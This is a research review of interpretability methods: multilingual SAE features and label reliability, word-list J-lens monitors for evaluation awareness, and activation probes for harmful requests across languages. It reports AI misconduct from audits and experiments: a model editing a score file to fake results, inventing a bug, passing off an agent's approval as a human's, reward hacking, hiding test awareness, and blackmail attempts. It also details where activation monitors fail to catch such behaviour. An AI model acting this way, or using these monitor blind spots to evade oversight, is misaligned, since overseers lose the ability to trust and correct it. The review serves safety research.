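If a feature is active on 40% of Turkish tokens and on 5% of tokens in each of two other languages, dividing each rate by their sum gives shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which have an entropy of 0.64. Equal shares would give 1.10, so low entropy means the feature is active mostly in one language.

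The study found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle and late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were concentrated in the early and middle layers. The total of 540 is small partly because the criteria were strict. A feature had to be active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the examples in its language, and its rate in every other language had to be less than half as high. A deception feature that worked only in English would have failed these criteria, since very few English sentences are about deception. The 540 features are general markers of a language, and the study did not count concept features that work in only one language.

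### Features tied to one script

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, asked whether such markers follow the language or its spelling. They used software to convert sentences in non-Latin scripts into Latin letters, then looked for language-specific features separately in each version. They compared the two sets with Jaccard similarity:

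overlap = (features in both sets) / (features in either set)

The overlap is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share nothing. It was typically below 0.3 between native and romanized text, and close to zero between romanized text and English. For Hindi, even removing the accent marks from the romanized text gave a largely different set. Shuffling the words of each sentence changed the sets much less, and the overlap often stayed above 0.7 in languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean.

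Verma and colleagues found the same separation in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, even though both models could translate romanized text adequately. An inability to process that text therefore does not explain the gap.

However, their method keeps only features that favour one language, so it discards any feature that responds to the same meaning across languages. The low overlap shows that a model's markers of language depend on script, but not whether its concepts do. An experiment on individual neurons supports this reading. When the researchers set the neurons tied to native-script Hindi to their average English values, Llama 3.2 1B switched to fluent English, so these neurons seem to control which language the model writes.

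Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, also objects that models rarely see romanized text of this kind. Converting Hindi into Latin letters therefore changes how natural the text is as well as its script. Serbian avoids the problem because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one into the other without loss. Belgrade, for example, can be written as Beograd or Београд.

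Karne's earlier study, *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared all the features active on 30 Serbian sentences in Gemma 3 models, not only those that mark language. Features overlapped by 0.58 on average for the same sentence in the two scripts, and by 0.28 for unrelated sentences in different scripts. The same-sentence overlap rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, although the two versions shared no tokens. Many features therefore respond to content in either script.

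### Labels from texts and labels from tokens

When a model labels a feature from the texts that activate it most, the label depends on which texts the model is given. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* gives the labels of two English-specific features, and neither label mentions English. One describes conversational and narrative fragments, and the other describes structural elements of formal writing, such as numbers and dates. The strongest examples were presumably all in English, which made the language easy to overlook.

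The researchers also tested how well labels predicted when language-specific features would be active. Predictions of activity were correct 85% of the time but covered only 64% of the cases in which the features were active.

The alternative is to label a feature by the tokens it promotes. In the simplest version, a researcher applies the logit lens to the feature's direction instead of an activation. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) has a language model turn the highest-scoring tokens into a description. This needs no example texts, so their language can't bias the label. But the vocabulary again limits what the label can express, and the tokens can point to the wrong language. When the researchers who identified the 540 language-specific features applied this method to them, features in early layers tended to promote generic tokens,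 often English ones, while features in later layers increasingly promoted tokens from their own language.

Many features do not promote any clear group of tokens. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, counted those that do by checking whether a feature's top ten tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and whether its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. About 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the earliest layers and more than half did in the last. These shares depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting examples.

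One feature that passed promoted "your" along with Thai, Lithuanian and Korean tokens for "your" or "you", so a token label can show that a feature works across languages. But the spelling test penalizes such features. A feature that promoted the word for "water" in ten scripts could fail the test despite having a clear meaning.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a measure that ignores spelling. Gurnee and colleagues apply the J-lens to a feature's direction d to get a score s for every token, then measure how sharply the scores peak. They call this the lens-kurtosis, κ:

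s = W_U J_ℓ d

κ = [average of (s − s̄)⁴] / [average of (s − s̄)²]² − 3

Here s̄ is the average score. Raising the differences to the fourth power gives a few extreme scores a very large weight. Scores that follow a bell curve have a κ of 0.

A feature labelled "numeric constraints and ranges" had a κ of 20.9, higher than that of 99.9% of features. Its top tokens included "limits", "Limit" and "lím", the start of the Spanish word for "limit". It was active on phrases such as "strictly positive", where the model was not about to write "limit". A feature for section headings in academic papers had a κ of 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated to headings.

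Some features have a high κ only because they push the model to write a particular token next. Gurnee and colleagues call a feature an output feature if, when it is strongly active, the actual next token is among the ten tokens it promotes most more than 10% of the time. After they excluded output features, about 15% of the dictionary had a high κ in the layers where that share was largest. Most features therefore aren't tied to a small set of tokens, and labels made from tokens would be largely uninformative for them.

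Low-κ features mostly handled syntax and bookkeeping, so few of them seem to be important concepts that lack a token. But κ may also be misleadingly low for concepts whose names take many forms. In a hypothetical vocabulary of 100 tokens, a feature that raises one token's score and leaves the others at zero has a κ of 95. If it raises ten tokens' scores equally, as a feature for a Finnish noun might, κ falls to 5. Nobody appears to have compared κ across languages.

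### The Serbian test

Most features have no useful token label, so users depend on labels written from texts. Karne tested whether features with such labels respond to the same content in another language or script.

The test used 3,600 texts, built from 300 professionally translated sentences from news, instructional and travel writing. Each sentence appeared in English, Russian, Serbian in Cyrillic and Serbian in Latin letters. Each version also had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked and corrected, and an unrelated sentence of similar length in the same language and script.

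Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and applied a public SAE with 16,384 features at each of its 62 layers. A feature counted as active on a text if its strength at the last token was above zero. The first analysis compared the sets of active features, averaged over all layers.

| What differs between the two texts | Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
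| Wording | English sentence and its paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
| Script, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| All of these and meaning | Unrelated English and Russian sentences | 0.13 |

At layer 31, a text had about 22 active features on average. For two sets of that size, an overlap of 0.39 means they share 12 or 13 features, and 0.13 means they share about five. Texts that share only their meaning therefore have many more features in common than unrelated texts do. Changing the script lowered the overlap less than rewording the sentence did. The conditions ranked similarly in Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from another group, although the overlaps were lower (0.48 across scripts).

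The second analysis looked at individual features. Karne chose them in two steps:

1. The feature had to be active on both the English sentence and the Russian paraphrase. These differ in script, language and wording, so a feature active on both probably responds to the content.
2. Its label had to describe content. Karne took labels by Claude Sonnet from Neuronpedia, which had them for layers 16, 31, 40 and 53. Another Claude model sorted them, and Karne discarded the third that described such things as formatting, particular tokens or a language.

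This left between 1,072 and 2,236 pairs of a feature and a sentence at each layer. For each version of the sentences, the miss rate was

miss rate = (pairs in which the feature is inactive on that version) / (all pairs)

A feature at layer 40 labelled "Olympic athletes", for example, was active on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Another feature at that layer, labelled "diseases and conditions", was inactive on a sentence about infectious diseases only when it was written in Latin-script Serbian.

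| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English (30.1% on average versus 7.3%). The ratio is that high partly because misses in English halved between layers 16 and 53, while misses in Serbian rose by less than half.

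The difference between the two scripts was too small to detect at layer 16 but clear at layer 53. It appeared in every topic category, from politics to travel. Still, most features responded to Serbian. At layer 53 they were active on about two thirds of the Cyrillic sentences, but on fewer than 4% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences.

The gap between English and Serbian was wider in the smallest model tested. In a late layer of Gemma 3 1B, features missed 5.9% of reworded English sentences and 53.8% of Serbian ones. In Gemma 3 12B, they missed 10.0% and 32.6%.

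### What a miss means

The selection favours English and Russian, because every feature in the test had to be active on the English original and the Russian paraphrase. This made each feature more likely to be active on a rewording of either. No feature had to be active on Serbian, so Karne treats the gaps between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because the selection didn't use Serbian text in either script.

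Reading only the last token, which is probably the full stop in most of these sentences, can also miss features. A feature for athletes might be active at the word "skier" but inactive by the end of the sentence. This would count as a miss, even though reading every position would have detected the feature.

Some misses may also occur because the model represents the concept more weakly in Serbian. These SAEs set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a drop of about 40% would turn it off. Karne also suggests that a more general feature may sometimes activate in place of the missing one.

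The most important qualification comes from 60 misses that Karne checked by hand. The labels at least partly fitted the features' strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" missed a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands. In such cases, the label fits the feature's inactivity in Serbian but not its activity in English and Russian. The percentages are rough because Karne did the check alone and knew the layer and script of each miss.

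The miss rate therefore measures how consistently a feature behaves across versions of a sentence, not how often the feature misses its labelled concept. The second rate could be higher or lower. To find it, Karne would have to remove every sentence that lacks the labelled concept, including those where the feature was active in Serbian.

The labels only determine which features enter the test, and the differences between languages and scripts come from the features themselves. The agreement between the Claude labels and a second set written by Gemini is therefore weak evidence about the quality of either. The ratio between scripts at layer 53 was 1.35 with one set and 1.36 with the other, and the result barely changed when Karne skipped the sorting of labels altogether.

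### Token counts or training coverage

Karne suggests that features work best on the forms of a language that the model saw most in training. The average miss rates fit this explanation and one based on tokenization equally well.

| Text | Average miss rate | Tokens per word | Estimated share of web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.1% | 1.24 | 40–45% |
| Russian | 15.3% | 1.88 | 6–7% |
| Serbian, Latin | 22.2% | 1.98 | 0.14–0.19% |
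| Serbian, Cyrillic | 26.1% | 2.26 | 0.06–0.08% |

(The last two shares divide the estimate for all Serbian pages by a 70:30 split between Latin and Cyrillic, which Serbia's internet domain registry reported in 2016. Gemma's actual training data may differ.)

To separate the explanations, Karne compared sentences whose token counts changed by different amounts between scripts. Writing a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic instead of Latin letters added 5.4 tokens on average, but the change ranged from 3 fewer tokens to 19 more. If splitting text into more tokens caused features to change, sentences that gained more tokens should have had less feature overlap between scripts. They did, but only slightly (r = −0.17), and the difference in token counts accounted for about 3% of the variation in overlap.

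This favours training coverage, though not decisively. The test used the overlap of all active features, averaged over every layer, while the gap in miss rates was measured on selected features and was largest in late layers. Token counts also don't show where the splits fall, and a word cut at a meaningful boundary may be easier to assemble than one cut elsewhere into the same number of pieces. Karne has released the sentences and code, so researchers could check whether the sentences that gain the most tokens also have the most misses at layer 53.

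Comparing Russian with Latin-script Serbian also suggests that coverage matters. Serbian takes only about 5% more tokens per word than Russian, yet features missed it 45% more often. Part of that difference arises because the selection favoured Russian. The small models that Harrasse and colleagues trained with a fixed tokenizer provide cleaner evidence that too little text can leave a feature missing in one language.

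Poor coverage could affect the dictionary as well as the model, because an SAE also learns from text. The public SAEs for Gemma 2 learned mainly from English. By the argument in *Tokenized SAEs*, the features in such a dictionary would represent common English patterns, even if the model represented the same content equally well in Serbian. Karne's study used one dictionary per layer for its main results and did not vary the dictionary's training text. Training one SAE on English and another on balanced text, both for the same model, would show how much of the gap comes from the dictionary. A probe trained on Serbian examples could also help, since it would not depend on the dictionary.

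All of these results come from languages with much in common. Serbian is closely related to Russian, which the selection used, and Gemma 3's tokenizer splits a Serbian word into only about two tokens. Nobody appears to have run the same test on Amharic, Odia or Turkish.

Karne suggests that labelling tools could use example texts from several languages, or flag features that respond inconsistently to translations of the same sentence. Either change would make labels more accurate, but the features would still respond to the same text as before. Even if the label for the "Olympic athletes" feature included a warning that the feature can miss Cyrillic Serbian, anyone looking for athletes in Cyrillic text would still need another feature or a probe.

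## Which kinds of concept a word-list monitor misses

A researcher can check a few transcripts by reading lens outputs token by token, but a company that runs millions of conversations needs a program that reads the activations and raises an alarm automatically. The simplest such program is a word-list monitor, which scores an activation using the lens scores of a few chosen tokens. It takes little compute, but someone has to choose the right words in advance, which is much easier for some concepts than for others.

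### Why laboratories want to read activations

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic wants better monitors of this kind. Most monitoring relies on a model's outputs and written reasoning, but models increasingly think without writing their thoughts down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions. Investigating such cases often requires knowing what the model was thinking when it acted.

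A monitor that reads only a model's text can misjudge how aware the model is of being tested. This matters because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the newer model mentioned being tested without being asked in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%, so a monitor that read only the text would have rated it less aware than the older one.

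### A monitor made of two words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* presents a word-list monitor for awareness of being tested. At a given token position and layer, it computes

score = (average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation") − (average log-probability of 100 control words)

The probabilities come from the J-lens, and the monitor averages the result over the middle layers. Most of the control words name everyday things, such as "recipe" and "guitar". Subtracting their average corrects for readouts in which ordinary words in general are more or less probable than usual.

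Suppose "fictional" has a log-probability of −7, "simulation" has −8 and the control words average −12. The score is then −7.5 + 12 = 4.5. With natural logarithms, the two words are about 90 times as probable as a typical control word. The subtraction also saves computing time, because softmax divides by the same total for every token and that total cancels out. The monitor therefore needs scores for only 102 tokens instead of the whole vocabulary.

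Gurnee and colleagues compared this score with results from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used NLAs to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test but did not say so. Gurnee and colleagues applied both methods to the start of every model turn in a set of automated audits, about 94,000 positions. The NLA method flagged 198 of them, or 0.2%. The word-list score separated these 198 positions from a subset of 594 others with an AUC of 0.853.

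AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen flagged position scores higher than a randomly chosen unflagged one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two flagged positions score 3.1 and 1.4, and three unflagged ones score 0.9, 1.2 and 2.0. The 3.1 is higher than all three unflagged scores and the 1.4 is higher than two, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.83.

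### Why most alarms would be false

AUC doesn't depend on how rare the flagged positions are, but the value of an alarm does. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct:

precision = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Here p is the share of positions that are truly positive, d is the share of those that the monitor detects, and f is the share of the other positions that it wrongly flags. Gurnee and colleagues report no alarm threshold, so the next table assumes one with d = 60% and f = 10%, which is plausible for an AUC of about 0.85.

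| Positions | Flagged by NLA | Not flagged | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset used for the AUC | 198 | 594 | 119 | 59 | 67% |
| All positions | 198 | about 93,800 | 119 | about 9,380 | 1.3% |

With the same monitor, two in three flags would be correct on the subset, but only one in 80 on the full set. A stricter threshold might lower the false-alarm rate to 1% and the detection rate to 20%, which would raise precision to only about 4%.

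These calculations treat the NLA verdicts as correct. Some of the apparent false alarms could be real awareness that the NLA method missed, and some of the 198 flags could be wrong, since NLA outputs sometimes contain made-up details. The AUC therefore measures how well two imperfect methods agree.

The score is more useful for comparing large groups of transcripts, where errors at single positions partly average out. Gurnee and colleagues found that steering Opus 4.6 toward the idea of a test raised the average score on all six sets of tasks they tried, while steering it toward ordinary conversation lowered the score. Rewriting test prompts to look like real requests lowered the average on all eleven sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight.

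They also compared 16 evaluations with real conversations and coding sessions, which averaged about 1.0. The highest-scoring evaluations were two to three points above that, but four of the 16 scored no higher than the coding sessions. The model may not have represented those four as tests, or it may have done so in terms other than "fictional" and "simulation".

### What happens when the words change

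Donnelly and colleagues tested different word lists on a model organism, a model trained to have a property researchers want to study. They trained Qwen3.5 27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that add the symbol § to an answer when they believe they are being tested. They then trained Qwen to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning. The symbol therefore shows when the model recognises a test, even though its reasoning rarely mentions it.

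The symbol appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in 14.8% of answers to prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations. When told it was not being evaluated, the model used the symbol in fewer than 1% of answers to every set of prompts. This suggests that the symbol reflects more than the format of the questions.

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the symbol from activations before it appeared, using a J-lens fitted on the original Qwen model. They compared 22 ways of scoring. One used "fictional" and "simulation" with a rebuilt list of control words. Others used only the word "evaluation" in up to three forms (with a space before it, without one, and capitalised), because each form is a separate token. The longest list included "exam", "benchmark", "graded", "audit" and "hypothetical". The most successful version of this list subtracted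 the score for words about ordinary use, such as "customer", "production" and "genuine".

That version did better than all the others just before the model began its reasoning. The table gives the AUC at that position.

| Prompts | "Fictional" and "simulation" | Longer list |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat: real conversations | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| BBH: reasoning problems | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| EvalAwareBench: harmful requests with hints of a test | 0.52 | 0.66 |
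| Triggers: harmful tasks with hints of a test | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.53 | 0.72 |

The extra words may not account for the whole improvement, because the longer list also used a different subtraction. Choosing the best of 22 scores on the same data makes that score look somewhat better than it is. The BBH result is also hard to interpret because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973.

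The longer list was not better everywhere. Halfway through the model's reasoning on EvalAwareBench, the two-word list scored 0.67 and the longer one 0.53. A developer would therefore have to choose the words and the positions together.

The two-word list may have done poorly because "being tested" covers several ideas, and a list that suits one can miss another. "Fictional" and "simulation" fit an invented story, such as the blackmail emails, but an exam question isn't fictional. Donnelly and colleagues found that the symbol tended to appear on prompts where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test item (a correlation of 0.42), but not where that model had suspected the user of testing it (−0.09).

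Poorly chosen words cannot be the only problem, because other methods did no better at the same position. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.66, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, reached 0.63. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable yet. One possible reason is that training taught the model to link exam-like prompts to the symbol without using the concept of a test each time. The study also provides little evidence about AI agents, because the symbol rarely appeared in agent tasks, even when the instructions mentioned an evaluation.

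### Six kinds of concept

| Kind of concept | Example | What a word list can do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | "Fake" | Check the word's own token | Measured |
| Compound | "Prompt injection" | Check for both words, each of which has other uses | One measured readout; error rates are an argument |
| Name | "Tchaikovsky" | Check the first piece, which other names may share | Measured for steering, argued for monitoring |
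| Diffuse abstraction | Being tested | Check a family of related words | Measured |
| Relation | Who deceives whom | Detect deception but not the roles | Argument, supported by two readouts |
| Automatic behaviour | Using the past tense, or a practised deception | Possibly nothing | Measured for tense, argued for deception |

A monitor that watches single words can pick up information that affects the model's behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for 28 tokens related to artificial situations, such as "fake", "scenario" and "mock". The share of responses in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

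However, the researchers chose the 28 tokens after seeing which ones the lens returned on the same prompts. A developer writing a list for unknown situations cannot do this. The list also needed word fragments, including "hypoth", "synth" and "bench", and some of these are ambiguous, since "synth" can also mean a musical instrument and "bench" can mean a seat.

The example of "prompt injection" comes from an audit of Claude Opus 4.5. When the model searched for interpretability research, the auditing program returned invented results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. While the model read them, the J-lens showed "prompt", "injection", "fake", "fraud" and "poison". The model left the results out of its answer. A monitor could require "prompt" and "injection" together, which should avoid most alarms about ordinary prompts and medical injections. But it would miss an attack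 whenever only one of the two words ranked high, and no one seems to have measured how often that happens.

The evidence for names comes from steering. The *Swan Lake* swap worked with directions for the composers' whole names but not with directions for the first tokens of those names. A monitor for a particular person or chemical would probably have the same problem if the name had no token of its own.

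Some words that reveal a diffuse abstraction are hard to predict. In one audit, Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance but edited the score file instead. As it decided to do this, the lens showed "realistic", probably because the model wanted the false numbers to look plausible. Few people would put "realistic" on a list of words about deception, and including it would cause many false alarms.

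Two other readouts show that a word list can miss relations, such as who is deceiving whom. In the prompt-injection case, "fake" and "fraud" appeared because someone was trying to deceive the model. In another audit, Opus 4.6 had a second agent approve its action and then presented the approval as a human's. The lens showed the same two words, but this time the model was the deceiver. A monitor that looked for those words would have raised the same alarm for a model resisting an attack and a model faking a human's permission.

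Automatic behaviour may produce no words for the monitor to match. Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for past tense and removed the part of it that lay in the J-space. The probe's reading still rose by six standard deviations on past-tense sentences, but "past" remained far down the J-lens list. The model evidently doesn't need the word to handle tense. They warn that well-practised misbehaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way, though they infer this from how models handle routine processing and have not observed a case.

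A word-list monitor can also give false positives. When the researchers told the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python, "python" rose sharply in the J-lens readout, while a similar probe for real Python code hardly changed. A listed word in the readout therefore shows that the model is representing the concept, but not that the concept describes what the model is doing. A monitor for "deceive" could raise an alarm when the model is only discussing deception in a novel.

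### Concepts that appear only briefly

A monitor can miss a concept even when its list includes the right word, if it checks the wrong position. Gurnee and colleagues had a model read lists of unrelated words and checked which of them were among the top 25 J-lens tokens at each comma. Only about six of the words read so far were in the top 25 anywhere in the middle layers, and only one or two at a single layer. Earlier words dropped out as the model read new ones.

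Demanding calculations can also crowd out other concepts. When the model had to keep a topic in mind while solving an arithmetic problem, the topic and the answer appeared together at only 9% of the relevant tokens, compared with the 29% expected by chance.

In another audit, Opus 4.6 failed to find a software bug and decided to invent one. The word "panic" appeared at the comma where it changed its plan. A monitor that read only the start of each turn, as in the test of the two-word score, would have missed it. Reading every token would catch more such cases, but it would also create many more chances for false alarms.

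### An auditor that reads the whole list

A language model can interpret words that nobody thought to list. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with an auditing agent, a copy of Opus 4.6 that investigated transcripts from the same model. The agent could choose any token position and see the top 25 J-lens tokens at one layer. They instructed it to look for themes and families of related words. Other agents received NLA explanations or SAE features instead.

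The test used six transcripts and 18 claims about what the model had been thinking. A judge gave each answer up to ten points, five for correctness and five for the quality of the evidence. The J-lens agent did about as well as the NLA agent on four transcripts and worse on the other two. The four involved awareness of being tested, planning a rhyme, replacing a calculator's wrong result and repeatedly writing a wrong answer.

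One of these involved reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score instead of doing what the user wants. The model had seen a scoring rule that rewarded even numbers, and when the user asked for an odd number, it answered 42. One claim was about whether the model registered that it had achieved a hidden goal and suspected an evaluation. The J-lens returned "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the agent considered weak evidence. The J-lens agent averaged 4.5 points on this transcript, compared with 10.0 for the NLA agent. The words fit the claim but don't show how the reward, the answer and the hidden goal are related.

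In the other case, the model replied in Russian to a message written in English. One claim was that the model already represented the user as Russian before the message mentioned vodka. The J-lens agent found no specifically Russian tokens that early and rejected the claim. The agent averaged 6.0 points against 9.9.

The correct answers came from the earlier NLA study, which favours the NLA agent. If an NLA had wrongly described the user as Russian, the J-lens agent would have lost points for a correct answer. The J-lens agent could also read only one layer, so the lens may have missed evidence at others. With six transcripts, the comparison gives at best a rough idea of the lens's value. A fixed word list would probably have done worse than the agent, which could choose which positions to read and use unexpected words such as "contestant".

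### Longer lists, filters and other tools

Gurnee and colleagues present their two-word score as a proof of concept and suggest a larger set of words. If the monitor averages log-probabilities, however, a longer list dilutes the effect of a single strong word. Suppose a model recognises an exam, so "exam" has a log-probability of −2 while every other listed word stays at −12, the same as the control words. In a list of two words, the average is −7 and the score is 5. In a list of ten, the average is −11 and the score falls to 1. Adding up the probabilities before taking the logarithm avoids this dilution because one strong word is enough to raise the score, but an innocent use of any listed word will then raise it too.

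Their second suggestion is to have a language model check each alarm and dismiss false ones, such as those raised by a real discussion of fiction. In the full set of positions above, the assumed monitor raised about 9,500 alarms, of which 119 were correct. If a filter kept 90% of the correct alarms and removed 95% of the false ones, about 107 correct and 469 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise from 1.3% to 19%. But the two stages together would still miss 91 of the 198 flagged positions, mostly because the filter can't recover the 79 that the word list missed.

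A better lens could reduce both kinds of error. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, which groups similar activations, fits a separate Jacobian to each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. It also uses the R-lens calculation and filters out irrelevant tokens. In their tests, it showed intermediate concepts more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens. It still has one matrix per layer, so an existing monitor could adopt it easily, but its entries remain single tokens.

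The remaining kinds of concept need tools with other outputs. A phrase-level method such as Concept Lens can check for "prompt injection" as a unit. An NLA can produce a description of who is deceiving whom. Running it only on the 9,500 alarms would take about a tenth of the computing time of running it on all 94,000 positions. The test with past tense suggests that a probe is more promising for behaviour that never enters the J-space.

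Probes can also target the kind of misbehaviour on which the J-lens agent did worst. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it efficiently enough for real-time use. But training a probe requires examples, which are much easier to collect for cheating on a scored task than for a form of deception nobody has seen before.

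## Whether activation monitors work equally well across languages

A developer can train a probe on harmful and harmless requests in English and then run it on conversations in any language. If the model answers a harmful request in Amharic, or the monitor misses one, at least one of three things has gone wrong:

| What goes wrong | Activations separate harmful from harmless | Model refuses | Monitor raises an alarm |
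|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not represent the harm | No | No | No |
| The model represents the harm but does not act on it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The model represents the harm but the monitor does not read it | Yes | Sometimes | No |

Only the last is a fault of the monitor. A monitor is especially useful when the model represents the harm but fails to refuse, because the monitor can still raise an alarm. No tool that reads the model's activations can help if the model does not represent the harm at all.

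When an English-trained probe for harm fails in Amharic, the model may not represent the harm, or it may represent it along a different direction. Refusal rates can't distinguish these cases because they show only whether the model refused. The most direct check is to train a second probe on Amharic examples.

### Harm that a model represents but does not refuse

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that models often represent harm in low-resource languages without acting on it. They tested three models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each of 23 languages, and grouped the languages by their share of pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive. The table shows how often the models refused harmful requests.

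| Languages | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 high-resource (over 1% of pages) | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| 7 medium-resource (0.1–1%) | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% |
| 6 low-resource (under 0.1%) | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |

To find out whether the models still represented the harm, Aziz and colleagues computed a harm direction from the ten high-resource languages, subtracting averages as Wang and colleagues did for refusal. A request's harm score is the dot product of its activation with this direction. Removing the direction in high-resource languages cut the refusal rate to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models, so the direction affects what the models do.

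The score also separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource languages. Across all 23 languages, the AUC was mostly above 0.85, even in several cases where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests scored lower than in high-resource languages, so fewer reached the range in which models refuse. One or two examples of each kind in the target language were often enough to find a better threshold.

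Qwen's results in Amharic are the clearest case of a model failing to refuse harmful requests that a classifier can detect. The unmodified model refused only 4.4% of harmful requests. A classifier trained on the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless Amharic examples recognised 83.6% of the harmful requests. The researchers strengthened the harm direction whenever the classifier detected harm, but 52.1% of all harmful requests were correctly detected and still answered. A monitor could have caught these requests even though steering did not make the model refuse them.

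*OMNIGUARD* (2025) also reports accurate detection in low-resource languages, using activations that are similar across languages. Aziz and colleagues' smaller classifier did about as well as OMNIGUARD, or better, in their own tests.

These results show that the activations contain information that distinguishes the two sets of requests. Whether that information is about harm depends on the harmless set, which came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

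### Why easy examples can hide a gap

If the harmful requests are about malware and the harmless ones are about recipes, a probe can separate them by topic alone. It could score almost perfectly and still confuse a request to spread malware with an analyst's request for help removing it. Researchers call the recipe requests easy negatives and the analyst's request a hard negative.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes for five models on English requests. The probes were trained on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests, and they reached an AUC of 0.996 to 0.999 on requests similar to the training data. On 70 pairs of requests that shared a topic and similar phrasing, the AUC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. With their original thresholds, the probes still detected at least 94% of the harmful requests, but they also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. A monitor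 that does very well on a standard test can therefore be unusable for people who work on sensitive topics, even in English.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, asked whether the problem is worse in other languages. They trained probes on English requests and tested them on translations into nine languages. The easy test used harmful requests and Alpaca instructions. The hard test used XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that look dangerous and 200 unsafe ones with similar wording. A question about how to kill a computer process, for example, resembles one about how to kill a person. (The paper describes the 200 unsafe prompts as safe, but it labels them as harmful in the experiment.)

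| AUC by language | Qwen2.5 7B, easy | Qwen2.5 7B, hard | Aya Expanse 8B, easy | Aya Expanse 8B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.995 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.994 | 0.965 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.999 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.977 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.983 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.912 | 0.547 |

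In Qwen, the probe does almost as well in Amharic as in English on the easy test, but little better than guessing on the hard one. Its performance in French barely changes between the two tests.

Besides the harmless examples, the harmful requests also changed between the tests, and so did the layer, from 13 to 23 in Qwen and from 3 to 20 in Aya. The test prompts were also translations of the prompts the probe was trained on. A high score in French may partly mean that the model represents a French sentence much like its English original, so the probe is effectively being tested on a training example.

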